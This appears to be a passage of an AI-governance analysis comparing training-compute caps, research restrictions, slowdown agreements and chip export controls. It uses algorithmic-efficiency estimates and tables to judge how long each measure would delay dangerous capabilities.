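A government that wants to slow AI development can cap training compute, restrict research, or do both. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would do both. It would limit training runs by FLOP, enforce the limits by tracking AI chips, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. According to Forethought, the largest permitted run would be 10²⁴ FLOP, and the argument for restricting research relies on the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Under a fixed cap, developers would eventually reach any given capability by waiting for better algorithms.

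Forethought argues that scale dependence makes the cap more durable. If much of the 3x came from larger runs, a cap would remove that part, and the case for banning research, which even the proposal's authors regard as undesirable in normal times, would be weaker. The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, so that algorithms have to become 100 times as efficient before a permitted run can reach it:

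| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Years until a capped run reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 16x | MIRI's median for recent models | 1.7 |
| 3x | Standard estimate | 4.2 |
| 1.9x | Curves for fixed compute of 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 |
| 1.57x | Yearly recipes and data in small runs | 10.2 |

Forethought's argument lengthens the estimate from about four years to about seven. The evidence from recent models would shorten it, which is more worrying for a regulator. But part of the 16x may come from distilling large models, and a cap would stop developers from training new ones to distil. The cap might also redirect research towards small runs, as the argument about directed technical change implies, and the slow rates in the last two rows would then not last.

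Barnett is much less optimistic about caps, since even very strict ones would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in his catalogue. He considers caps on the total FLOP a developer may use in a period, for example 10²¹ a month, and caps on the hardware it may own, for example five H100 chips. He expects both to work less well than his count suggests, because researchers could run smaller experiments or run them for longer.

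The two findings are compatible because they concern different terms of the equation. Barnett's result suggests that x · e is small for many methods, so a limit on experiments would leave much of the search for new methods intact. Forethought argues that s · c is large, so a limit on training runs would reduce the gains from discoveries. Under such a limit, researchers could well have discovered the transformer, but they would have seen a much smaller gain over the LSTM. A cap on training runs should therefore slow progress at the frontier without stopping researchers from finding new ideas.

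Barnett's conclusion may also stop being true. If the compute used to develop each innovation keeps growing, even much looser caps could slow the search for new ones by 2028. He recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### Slowing the pace of development

Some proposals aim to slow development down without setting a permanent ceiling, for instance through an agreement that the leading companies will enlarge their training runs more slowly. The effect depends on which compute the agreement covers. The equation from Whitfill and colleagues, with their values for OpenAI and compute growth of 4.1x a year, gives these results:

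| Training runs | Experiment compute | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing | Keeps growing | 3.5x a year |
| Frozen | Keeps growing | 1.8x a year |
| Keep growing | Frozen | 1.9x a year |
| Frozen | Frozen | Slows towards zero |

Freezing only the largest training runs would roughly halve the growth rate, measured in logarithms. Final runs account for a minority of developers' research spending, so companies could still use most of their chips to search for better algorithms. Outsiders would find those experiments harder to monitor than one large run. The model leaves out scale dependence, which would make a freeze on training runs more effective than the table suggests, and automated researchers, which would make every kind of freeze less effective.

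Other proposals would let compute grow but restrain algorithms. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a plan in which the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while governments slow algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to work worse than its supporters assume, because a millionfold increase in compute makes methods that depend on scale much easier to notice. If a new method broke even with current ones at 10²⁶ FLOP and had the transformer's advantage in slope over the LSTM, it would give a gain of about 93x at 10³², and developers would have an enormous incentive to use it.

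This calculation assumes that another such method exists. If Liu and Gore are right that changes to a transformer rarely alter its slope, larger runs would reveal no improvement that large, and restraining algorithms would be about as hard as it is now. Forethought calls scale dependence only moderate evidence against policies of this kind.

Barnett thinks export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for experiments like those in his catalogue. But even if a country with fewer chips can discover the same methods, it has to apply them in smaller training runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that, to the extent that the gains depend on scale, developers with the most compute benefit most from each new method. Export controls would then preserve a lead in capability even if they did nothing to stop the ideas from spreading.
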